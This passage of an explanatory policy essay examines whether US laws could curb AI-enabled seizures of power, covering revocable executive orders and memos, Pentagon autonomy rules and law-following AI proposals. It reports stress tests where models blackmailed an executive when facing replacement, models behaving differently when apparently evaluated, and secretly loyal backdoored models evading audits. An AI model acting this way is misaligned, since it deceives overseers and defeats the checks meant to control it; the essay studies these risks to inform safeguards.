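# Political feasibility of laws against AI-enabled seizures of power

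## What is an AI-enabled seizure of power, and why is it hard to legislate against?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal or unconstitutional seizure or retention of power by a small group, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does work that once needed many willing people. There is no known case. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a handful of people, or even one person, could carry out such a coup in an established democracy once AI surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

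Laws could make an AI-enabled seizure of power harder. But the person best placed to seize power may be the president, who signs the laws, directs the agencies that apply them and oversees the prosecutors who enforce them. Such a law therefore has to pass and then hold against a hostile executive, meaning a president or government that wants to evade, repeal or ignore the limits it sets. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the United States.

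### Three kinds of abuse

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive ones. In a military coup, officers seize key buildings and announce that they have won. In an executive coup, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. He gives Venezuela as the clearest complete case and Hungary as a recent partial one. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, and executive coups worry him more, even without AI.

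AI-enabled seizures of power exist only in scenarios. In one from the 2025 report, a government centralises AI development on security grounds, and the president restricts the strongest hacking tools to a few senior officials while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the robots, disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

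Covert government use of AI is already happening. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a lecture by a University of Minnesota law professor, describes leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies that pass as authentic. According to Rozenshtein, the Chinese government has used the system to suppress protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. Readers do not know that a government wrote the replies, so they have no reason to complain.

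Executive misuse short of a coup is the least clear category, since much of it may be lawful. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees options that included returning to the office or resigning. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to sort the replies. It later asked staff to list their week's work and used AI to judge whether that work was critical. Rozenshtein worries that software that can rate a job can also rate tone, loyalty or dissent. He gives no evidence that DOGE used it that way, but he points out that federal workers have little legal privacy in their work messages, so the Constitution would probably not prevent it.

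### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues trace the coup risk to three developments. One is an AI workforce with "singular loyalty," meaning that it follows one leader's instructions. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In their military example, an army under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robots. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but doesn't make clear which comes first if they conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Scrutiny might catch the flaw, but a commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want obedient weapons, and wars and emergencies shorten the review. Davidson says in the podcast that, under current law, it might be entirely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president.

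A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues worry most about secret loyalties that originate inside an AI company. In their scenario, a chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems tells them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the army eventually buys one of these systems. In 2025 they thought it would still be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. However, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that researchers can already train crude versions into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that these versions go undetected in audits limited to questioning the model from outside. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that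 regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior falls far short of a plot, but users had no reason to expect it.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best AI models. Rising costs and government centralisation could leave only a few leading AI projects, and executives or officials within them could demand unmonitored use of those models. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a lead of a few months over rivals, regulators and Congress would be an enormous advantage. Whoever had exclusive access could use the models to find security holes in military systems or loopholes in the constitution.

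These developments reinforce one another, because openly loyal AI staff can install secret loyalties and privileged access helps to hide them. How close any of this is depends on how AI is deployed as well as on what it can do. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) states that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. In these roles, the models advise soldiers rather than replace them.

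### Five ways AI enlarges the presidency

Rozenshtein argues that current AI, or AI developed in the next few years, is enough to stretch powers that presidents already hold.

His account begins with emergency powers. The United States has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and courts usually defer to a president who invokes one. In practice, these powers were limited because crises ended. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make the threat permanent, and surveillance that officials set up for one attack would stay in place for the next.

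His second mechanism is perfect enforcement. There are far more federal rules than officials can enforce, so prosecutors and agencies choose which cases to pursue, and the Supreme Court has accepted this discretion because resources are scarce. An AI system that flagged every visa overstay would end that scarcity, and people would face penalties that Congress set assuming officials would let small cases go. Davidson and colleagues instead fear that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws only against opponents. This selective enforcement seems more likely, since a president who enforced every law against everyone would penalise his own voters too. Both kinds of abuse would still need people to make the arrests.

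The third is information dominance, which rests on a gap in free-speech law, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Staff and money used to limit how much the government could say, but AI can send each citizen a different message at almost no cost. The fourth is secrecy in national security. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe AI that its own operators cannot explain, used inside programmes that Congress and the courts can barely see. A cyber operation may be over before any legislator hears of it.

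The last mechanism is the president's control over the executive branch. Under the doctrine of the unitary executive, all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must be able to direct and dismiss those who use it, but in practice no president could supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches and orders that checks every memo for agreement with his views and supplies a presidential opinion on matters he has never considered. In a reply, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to gain more power from information flowing the other way, up to a single advisory model in the Oval Office. A president could use both kinds of model.

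### The hands that could refuse

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, describes the change behind both accounts. Illegitimate power grabs have needed "many hands": soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, but AI could do their work instead.

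Officials and soldiers have sometimes refused orders, with mixed results. Some South Korean officers balked at orders during the short-lived martial law of December 2024. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the third in line then carried out the dismissal. The refusals attracted publicity and gained time.

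A plotter would not have to replace every soldier with AI, either. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters need to make success look certain. Sixty troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to one person and the rest defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

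In Rozenshtein's civilian version, AI replaces civil servants who might stall a directive and prosecutors who might decline a case. Losing them also weakens ordinary law, because most limits on an executive depend on someone inside who objects, leaks or testifies. A statute is hard to enforce from outside if nobody inside will report violations. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power needs and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, but this is a company policy that Anthropic can change.

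### How a limit becomes American law

American rules come in ranks, and a lower rule cannot override a higher one.

| Rule | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress propose an amendment; three-quarters of the states ratify it | The same bodies, by another amendment; the Supreme Court can also reread the text |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Congress, by another statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
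| Regulation | An agency, using power a statute gives it, usually after public comment | The agency, usually by the same procedure; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The president alone | Any later president, with a signature |
| Agency memo | An agency head or White House office | The same office, or whoever runs it next |

DiNapoli observes that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which the president is not legally bound to follow. They are also easy to withdraw. For example, the Trump administration reversed President Biden's executive order on AI (Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Codifying these restrictions would mean putting them into a statute. Rozenshtein regards a constitutional amendment, which ranks above a statute, as out of reach; the last one dates from 1992.

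A statute needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Under the Senate's filibuster, most bills also need 60 of its 100 votes to reach a final vote. The Democrats, who won both chambers in the 2026 midterms, will hold 56 Senate seats, according to Phillips (2026), in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*. They will need votes from at least four Republicans to bring most bills to a final vote.

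A simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster. President Trump pressed Republicans to do so in 2026, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Abolishing it would help less than it seems with a law the president opposes, because he can veto it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes this point about the coming Congress, whose reforms might achieve little before 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. A president can therefore block a law limiting his own power with the support of only 34 senators.

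The people most able to abuse AI can often veto laws against abusing it. Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a veto-proof majority in a polarised Congress, and adds that both parties want presidential power when they hold the presidency. Even an enacted limit would depend on the president's own agencies, which could interpret it narrowly or classify the systems it covers.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published under the pseudonym nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%. The author admits that the figures are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning behind the ranking is sound enough,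 because a company has to get past its own government, which has the motive and the means to stop it. Laws against a corporate coup should be easier to pass than laws against a presidential one, since presidents lose nothing by them.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still think safeguards are worth having, partly because many leaders would be opportunists who might never attempt a coup unless they already had the means. On that view, a law that a leader could remove can still do some good if it is in force early, though it does much less against a president who already has a plan.

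### Three tests

Any proposed limit can be put to three questions: can it pass, can it be undone, and can anyone outside the executive enforce it?

A hypothetical statute might bar federal agencies from using AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) to track, disperse or arrest people at a peaceful protest. If the president felt targeted and vetoed it, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override the veto. Under a friendlier president, the bill would still need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and some of them would ask for exceptions so that police could watch a crowd for gunmen. An executive order with the same wording could take effect immediately, but the next president could revoke it.

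Once the law is passed, it is hard to repeal, because a hostile president's party would need 60 Senate votes for as long as the filibuster lasts. But he may not need to repeal it, because he can call a protest a riot or invoke the law's exception for gunmen every time.

The ban looks weakest on enforcement. If a breach is a federal crime, prosecutors who answer to the president decide whether to bring charges. Congress could add a private right of action, which would let affected people sue without waiting for a prosecutor. But a protester could use it only if she found out that an AI system had identified her in the crowd.

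## How easily can a president withdraw today's rules on government AI?

A president can usually withdraw limits on government AI without Congress, because most of them are orders, memos and directives. Since January 2025, President Trump has replaced most of the ones his predecessor issued.

### What the law requires

A president can revoke an executive order on his first day in office, without giving notice or reasons. Anyone who challenges the revocation in court has few legal grounds, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that lets people challenge arbitrary agency decisions, doesn't cover the president himself. The Supreme Court held this in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992).

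Memos are almost as easy to replace. Most memos on civilian AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and administration. The Act lets agencies issue internal guidance without public comment, and the Supreme Court held in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that they can change it without public comment too.

A formal regulation takes longer to remove because the agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the serious ones and give reasons that a court can review. This usually takes a year or more. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to skip the comment stage when repealing regulations they considered unlawful, citing the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. A hostile executive may therefore try to avoid even this delay, though a court can reinstate a regulation that an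 agency repeals improperly.

None of the main rules on government AI is a formal regulation, so their defenders would have to rely on DHS v. Regents of the University of California (2020), in which the Supreme Court stopped an administration from withdrawing a memo. The Department of Homeland Security had used the memo in 2012 to set up a programme protecting people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children, and in 2017 it announced the programme's end. The Court ruled five to four that the department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the attached benefits, and should have weighed how far people had come to depend on the programme. Nobody disputed that the department could end the programme with better reasons, but the lawsuits kept it running for almost three years.

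The DACA recipients in *Regents* could point to jobs and degrees as evidence that they had relied on the program. A memo on AI tells officials what to test and record, and someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm would struggle to show that she had planned her life around the memo. *Regents* would therefore probably not prevent a president from withdrawing it.

A president may be able to depart from an order without withdrawing it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the gist of several secret Justice Department legal opinions. According to one, a president who departs from an executive order hasn't violated it, because he has in effect modified or waived it. On that reasoning, the published text can stay in place while the government stops following it.

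### Biden's order and the budget office's memos

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and told OMB to write rules for agencies' use of AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in a single order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions.

Three days later Trump signed a second order to deal with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. It told officials to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, which left them room to keep some earlier measures. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order more broadly, as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced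 models. The reporting duty lapsed, because Commerce had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but hadn't finished it when Biden left office. If it had, Trump's officials would have had to give notice and reasons before removing it.

OMB's March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses, and apply minimum safeguards to any AI that affected people's safety or rights. A companion memo that autumn set rules for buying AI. OMB replaced both in April 2025, 70 days after Trump ordered a rewrite.

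The main replacement, M-25-21, kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and many of the safeguards, including advance testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. It dropped the requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply with the earlier memo, so its safeguards were mandatory for about four months before M-25-21 replaced it and gave agencies another year to apply its own version. For most of that year, agencies could use systems that affected people's rights without applying the safeguards that both administrations had endorsed.

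### The list of prohibited uses

Neither OMB memo covers national security systems, where the danger of an AI-enabled coup is greatest. Biden covered those systems in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, and a companion framework. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track or target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing human involvement from the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

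The list stayed in place for more than 16 months after Biden left office. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in a single sentence in its third section. The White House explained the decision in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which accuses the old memorandum of burdening AI adoption with ideological mandates and making the military dependent on single vendors.

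The new memorandum also sets limits. National security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". They must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for this. EPIC, a privacy group, calls the language lip service, with little guidance on how to comply. EPIC has a point, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids. Some of the old bans had the same weakness, but the ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights was specific enough for an analyst to recognise a breach and object to it.

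The old guidance ended the day the memorandum was signed, but officials had 90 days to write a classified annex and a new governance policy for national security systems, modelled where appropriate on M-25-21. Until they finished, agencies had general principles instead of a list.

The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This is standard wording, and Biden's version had it too. Nobody outside the executive could have sued over a breach of the old list or over its removal.

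### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has lasted much longer. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and it has survived three changes of party in the White House. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under Biden, approved the current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of such weapons. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief review it again before the military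 fields it. Several kinds of system are exempt from this review, including weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, provided officials approve them. It doesn't require a human operator in the loop, although the Pentagon told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that there has always been one under the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment has never had a clear definition.

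The directive is also a weak safeguard against a coup because it mainly addresses weapons that malfunction or hit unintended targets. A robot that did exactly what the president ordered would satisfy much of it, because a human would have made the decision. Lawyers must review each weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, but all the reviewers serve under the president, and the directive doesn't require weapons to refuse illegal orders.

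The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may have lasted partly because it has restricted people so little that few had reason to repeal it. Before the 2023 rewrite, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. He still credited the policy with establishing a commitment to human judgment, and he may be right, since a review that nobody requests can deter people from proposing weapons that would need it.

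NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning against a rapid rewrite and asking how he would limit the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The secretary doesn't need consent from anyone outside the executive branch to revise the directive. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would put the review process into statute. For now, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that the directive "could be rescinded at any point".

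### Trump's own orders

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Forethought thinks these requirements are great and wants Congress to refine them and write them into law. Rozenshtein worries about a model trained on the president's opinions, so requiring government AI to be neutral is useful. But under the order, officials who answer to the president judge what counts as neutral, and they can make exceptions for national security systems. A president who wanted a partisan model could revoke the order or call his model neutral.

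The order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Security agencies run a classified testing process to decide which models qualify, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days. The final text rules out any licensing requirement, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government could still use its review to extract concessions from developers.

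Klare sees both June directives as a more cautious turn, while EPIC sees the national security memorandum as a removal of guardrails. They are judging different things, as the access order lets the government see more of what companies build and the memorandum loosens the limits on what the government itself may do. Together, the directives bring the country slightly closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, since security agencies can see a new model before Congress or the public does. This is a mild version of the problem, because the early access lasts a month at most and companies can decline to take part.

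### Why some rules outlast the president who wrote them

The AI inventories are the hardest of these rules for a president to withdraw. Trump first ordered agencies to compile them in December 2020, Biden left that order in place, and in 2022 Congress wrote the duty into the annual defense bill. When Trump's officials rewrote Biden's memos in 2025, they could change the form of the inventories but couldn't abolish them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also requires OMB to issue guidance on agency AI and keep updating it. An administration can therefore weaken M-25-21, but it can't lawfully leave agencies with no guidance.

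Agencies don't always comply with statutes. OMB's first guidance under the 2020 act was due in 2021 and came out in March 2024. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found gaps or errors in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI uses. The inventory law also lets agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement and national security information, which would include any covert programme. Congress imposed the inventory requirement for five years, so it expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

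Other limits would remain if a president revoked an AI order, because they predate AI. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies keep and share records about people, whatever software they use, and the Fourth Amendment restricts searches. Both have gaps that AI widens.

Rules also last when a new administration finds them useful, though this doesn't protect rules that a president finds inconvenient. The defense secretary adopted the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI in a February 2020 memo, during Trump's first term, and Biden's Pentagon built them into Directive 3000.09 three years later. The position of chief AI officer survived in 2025 for much the same reason, since an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly needs someone in each agency to push for it.

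### The case for letting presidents revoke

A president who wins an election should be able to change how the executive branch works. Biden's order never went through Congress, so it had no stronger democratic mandate than Trump's decision to revoke it. If presidents could bind their successors by executive order, an outgoing president could lock in bad rules, including ones that served his own side. A later president could cancel the early-access scheme as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

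Changing technology is also a strong argument against writing these rules into statute. Rules that name particular techniques or thresholds go out of date within a few years, and Congress passes few bills, so it would be slow to update them. Horowitz pointed out that the original weapons directive predated both the Pentagon's AI centre and its ethical principles. Forethought accepts that some safeguards may slow adoption, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it loses to a foreign rival.

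These arguments work well for testing procedures and purchasing rules, but they are much weaker for a ban on tracking people because they exercised their rights. No election gives a president a mandate for such tracking, and no advance in AI makes it acceptable. Limits and permissions are equally revocable in law, but a limit stops working as soon as a president withdraws it, whereas the databases, models and habits that agencies build under a permissive order remain after a successor revokes the order. Congress can set the duty in a statute and leave the details to a memo, as it did with the inventories.

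| Rule | Legal form | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (14110) | Executive order | Any president | Same day | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| OMB's 2024 memos on agency AI | White House office memos | OMB, on its own or on the president's orders | 70 days from Trump's instruction | March 2024 to April 2025 |
| OMB's 2025 replacements | White House office memos | OMB, though a statute requires some guidance | Weeks | Since April 2025 |
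| NSM-25 and its prohibited uses | Presidential memorandum and framework | Any president | Same day | October 2024 to June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential memorandum | Any president | Same day | Since June 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department directive | Secretary or deputy secretary of defense; the president can order it | No legal minimum; Trump allowed 90 days for the update | Since 2012; rewritten 2023; update ordered June 2026 |
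| Order on ideologically neutral AI | Executive order | Any president | Same day | Since July 2025 |
| Order on early access to frontier models | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Any president; a company can also decline | Same day | Since June 2026 |
| AI-use inventories | Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Months or years | Since 2022; expires early 2028 |

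## Which laws have researchers proposed?

Researchers have proposed several statutes that could replace these revocable rules, but few have drafted one in the detail a bill needs. A bill has to name the people it binds, state what they must or must not do, and make clear what evidence would prove a breach. Ordinary records would reveal some breaches, but detecting others would require tests that nobody has built yet.

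### Loyal agents and henchmen

The most developed proposal is law-following AI, meaning AI systems that refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025) that AI agents able to do a human expert's computer work should be loyal to their users, but only within the law.

They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm the user more than it helped. A henchman would obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would expose the cargo. But it would break the law whenever it expected its user to get away with it. Prosecutors couldn't tempt it with a plea bargain, and its owner could erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to buy henchmen if they can, because every refusal puts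 the user at a disadvantage.

The contrast between people and AI agents matters most in government. In her dissent in Trump v. United States (2024), the case that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the navy's SEAL Team Six to kill a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that human commandos would have a duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed. Neither applies to AI agents. They also describe a less dramatic case that seems more likely to happen, in which AI agents at the tax authority pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that a court could examine.

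Lawsuits over rights violations would also lack a defendant if AI agents replaced officials. A prison warden who withholds a prisoner's prescribed medicine can be sued under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue any "person" who violates their rights under state authority. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI agent in the warden's job that deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The agent isn't a "person", the staff didn't know, and in some states the state itself is immune, so a prisoner there would have nobody to sue.

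### How the duty would read

Strictly speaking, an AI agent can't break the law today, because the law binds only people and organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights. They argue that the law could reasonably require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a debate at a 2025 conference in Cambridge over whether the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves. Some scholars feared that this would draw attention away from developers. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights of its own, such as a right to counsel. A bill could avoid much of this dispute by requiring agents to refuse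 any act that would be illegal for a human official, and by placing the penalties on people.

The Fordham article offers sample wordings for the people at each stage:

- A developer would have to take reasonable care that an agent is law-following.
- Nobody could knowingly possess an agent that is not, apart from listed exceptions.
- Whoever deploys such an agent would be strictly liable, meaning liable without any proof of carelessness.
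- A user would be liable for knowingly using one.

The wording of such a law would determine what has to be proved in court. Under strict liability, a victim would have to show only that the agent was not law-following, whereas a law requiring that an official acted "knowingly" would protect one who deliberately avoided asking whether it was.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact would restrain a government, because its officials have broad immunity and its wrongdoing is hard to detect. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that Congress use its control of spending to let agencies buy and run AI agents only after proving, by a method that Congress specifies, that the agents are law-following. The rule would cover the government's most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, prosecution and prisons, and could exempt harmless work such as designing leaflets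 for national parks.

If an agency may deploy an AI agent only after the agent passes a test, a breach is easy to prove, because one only has to check whether the agency had a passing result before deployment. However, an agency that answers to the president could set an easy test.

The article also suggests ways to make lawless agents less useful: courts could set aside directives that such agents issue, and Congress could require government AI agents to run only on chips that reject uncertified software. It raises doubts about banning government AI agents altogether, partly because officials may need trusted AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

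### Which laws, and who settles a doubtful case

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey the most important laws, not every law. They give priority to the Constitution, the core of criminal law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for harm), and they care little about jaywalking. They also accept that an agent should sometimes run a legal risk, since one that stopped at every doubt would be of little use. Participants at the Cambridge workshop added that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of.

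Many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The article suggests inferring an agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning. For example, the law might treat an agent as knowing whatever information its user gave it. Courts already infer human intent from outward evidence, so this looks like a solvable drafting problem. However, developers disagree about how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

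When the law is unclear, an agent that relied on its own reading might reach a conclusion that no court would accept and then act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. American federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law and have to predict what the state's highest court would decide. The agent would have to ignore some accurate predictions, for instance that a judge would take a bribe or that the president would pardon everyone involved.

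This method is weak because courts never rule on many of the limits that bind the executive, especially in national security. An agent would have few rulings to base its predictions on in the cases where a coup is most likely to start. International law on warfare is also hard to predict, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on a judgment of military advantage that nobody can reduce to a formula.

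Davidson and colleagues warn that if widely deployed AI deferred completely to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup by reinterpreting the rules. People would ignore a supreme court that suddenly awarded itself the powers of the legislature, but obedient AI might comply. They suggest training AI to predict what the body would say in good faith, though they admit that this is less well defined than what it actually says. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that a single district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. They propose sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country.

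Military AI could also stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, a suggestion cited in the Fordham article. Their abstention could decide the outcome if a plotter secretly controlled some of the machines and the rest did nothing.

### Can anyone build it, and prove it?

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the proposal for law-following AI legally workable but technically unproven. The law already imposes duties on entities that are not legal persons. For example, British regulators authorise certain investment trusts before they open and can wind them up for misconduct. They could license AI agents in much the same way.

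The technical objection is that an agent may only pretend to comply. Anthropic ran stress tests in which 16 leading models of the time worked in simulated companies and faced either replacement or a conflict with their goals. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and direct instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. In a separate experiment, five of 25 models responded differently to harmful requests depending on whether the models seemed to be under evaluation or in real use. An agent like that could pass a certification test and break the law afterwards.

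Hernandez Delgado also doubts that law is an easier target than ethics. An agent that follows the letter of a law will look for gaps in it, and one that follows the spirit has to judge the law's purpose, which brings back the disputes over values that law-following was meant to avoid. This argument seems right for vague laws but much weaker for clear ones, since an agent doesn't have to make a subtle judgment about the purpose of the murder statute to see that an order to kill a senator is illegal.

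AI's rapid improvement at legal work has undercut doubts about whether it can understand legal rules at all. *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) found that models struggled to apply the Bluebook, the long and convoluted manual of American legal citation, and concluded that law-following AI might be far off. But while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades by spring 2025. This progress does little to answer Hernandez Delgado, because an agent can know the law and still break it.

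There is also some encouraging evidence that AI models will refuse illegal requests. Researchers in Luxembourg gave eight models 322 requests that would violate the laws of war, and most models refused more than 90% of them. However, these requests were openly illegal, whereas a president's order would come with a legal justification. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists further methods, including training language models on statutes and case law and adding formal legal rules to them, and warns that some may work much better than others.

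A statute would still need a test of legal compliance. Hernandez Delgado found no agreed way to measure it and proposed a benchmark that would check whether a model's refusals hold up under pressure, over long conversations and when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. The benchmark would also count refusals of lawful requests, and agents would retake it whenever their tools or duties changed. But Hernandez Delgado argues against waiting for a perfect method, since lawmakers already expect people to break rules and provide for catching them.

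### When the president's lawyers approve the order

The president can issue legal interpretations that bind every executive-branch agency, but usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 the office approved waterboarding, and in 2009 the attorney general said he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on its advice in good faith. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published by Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list the growing use of such legal opinions to immunise legally dubious actions among the trends that worry them.

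A statute that only required government AI to follow the law would leave this route open. The president would order the act, his lawyers would write an opinion calling it legal, and an agent that accepted the opinion would comply. Human officers might also comply, but some would resign or talk to a reporter.

Congress could instead tell agents to predict how courts would rule and give no weight to the office's opinions. The objection is that an agent would then refuse an order that the president had declared lawful, which may intrude on his constitutional authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress can do this, but they want the argument to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power.

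A better draft would probably name forbidden acts instead of relying on the word "illegal". A rule that no AI agent may take part in detaining a member of Congress would be harder for a lawyer to reinterpret than a rule against unlawful detention. It would also be more rigid, since police sometimes have to arrest members of Congress for crimes, but human officers could still make those arrests.

### Records, signatures and suppliers

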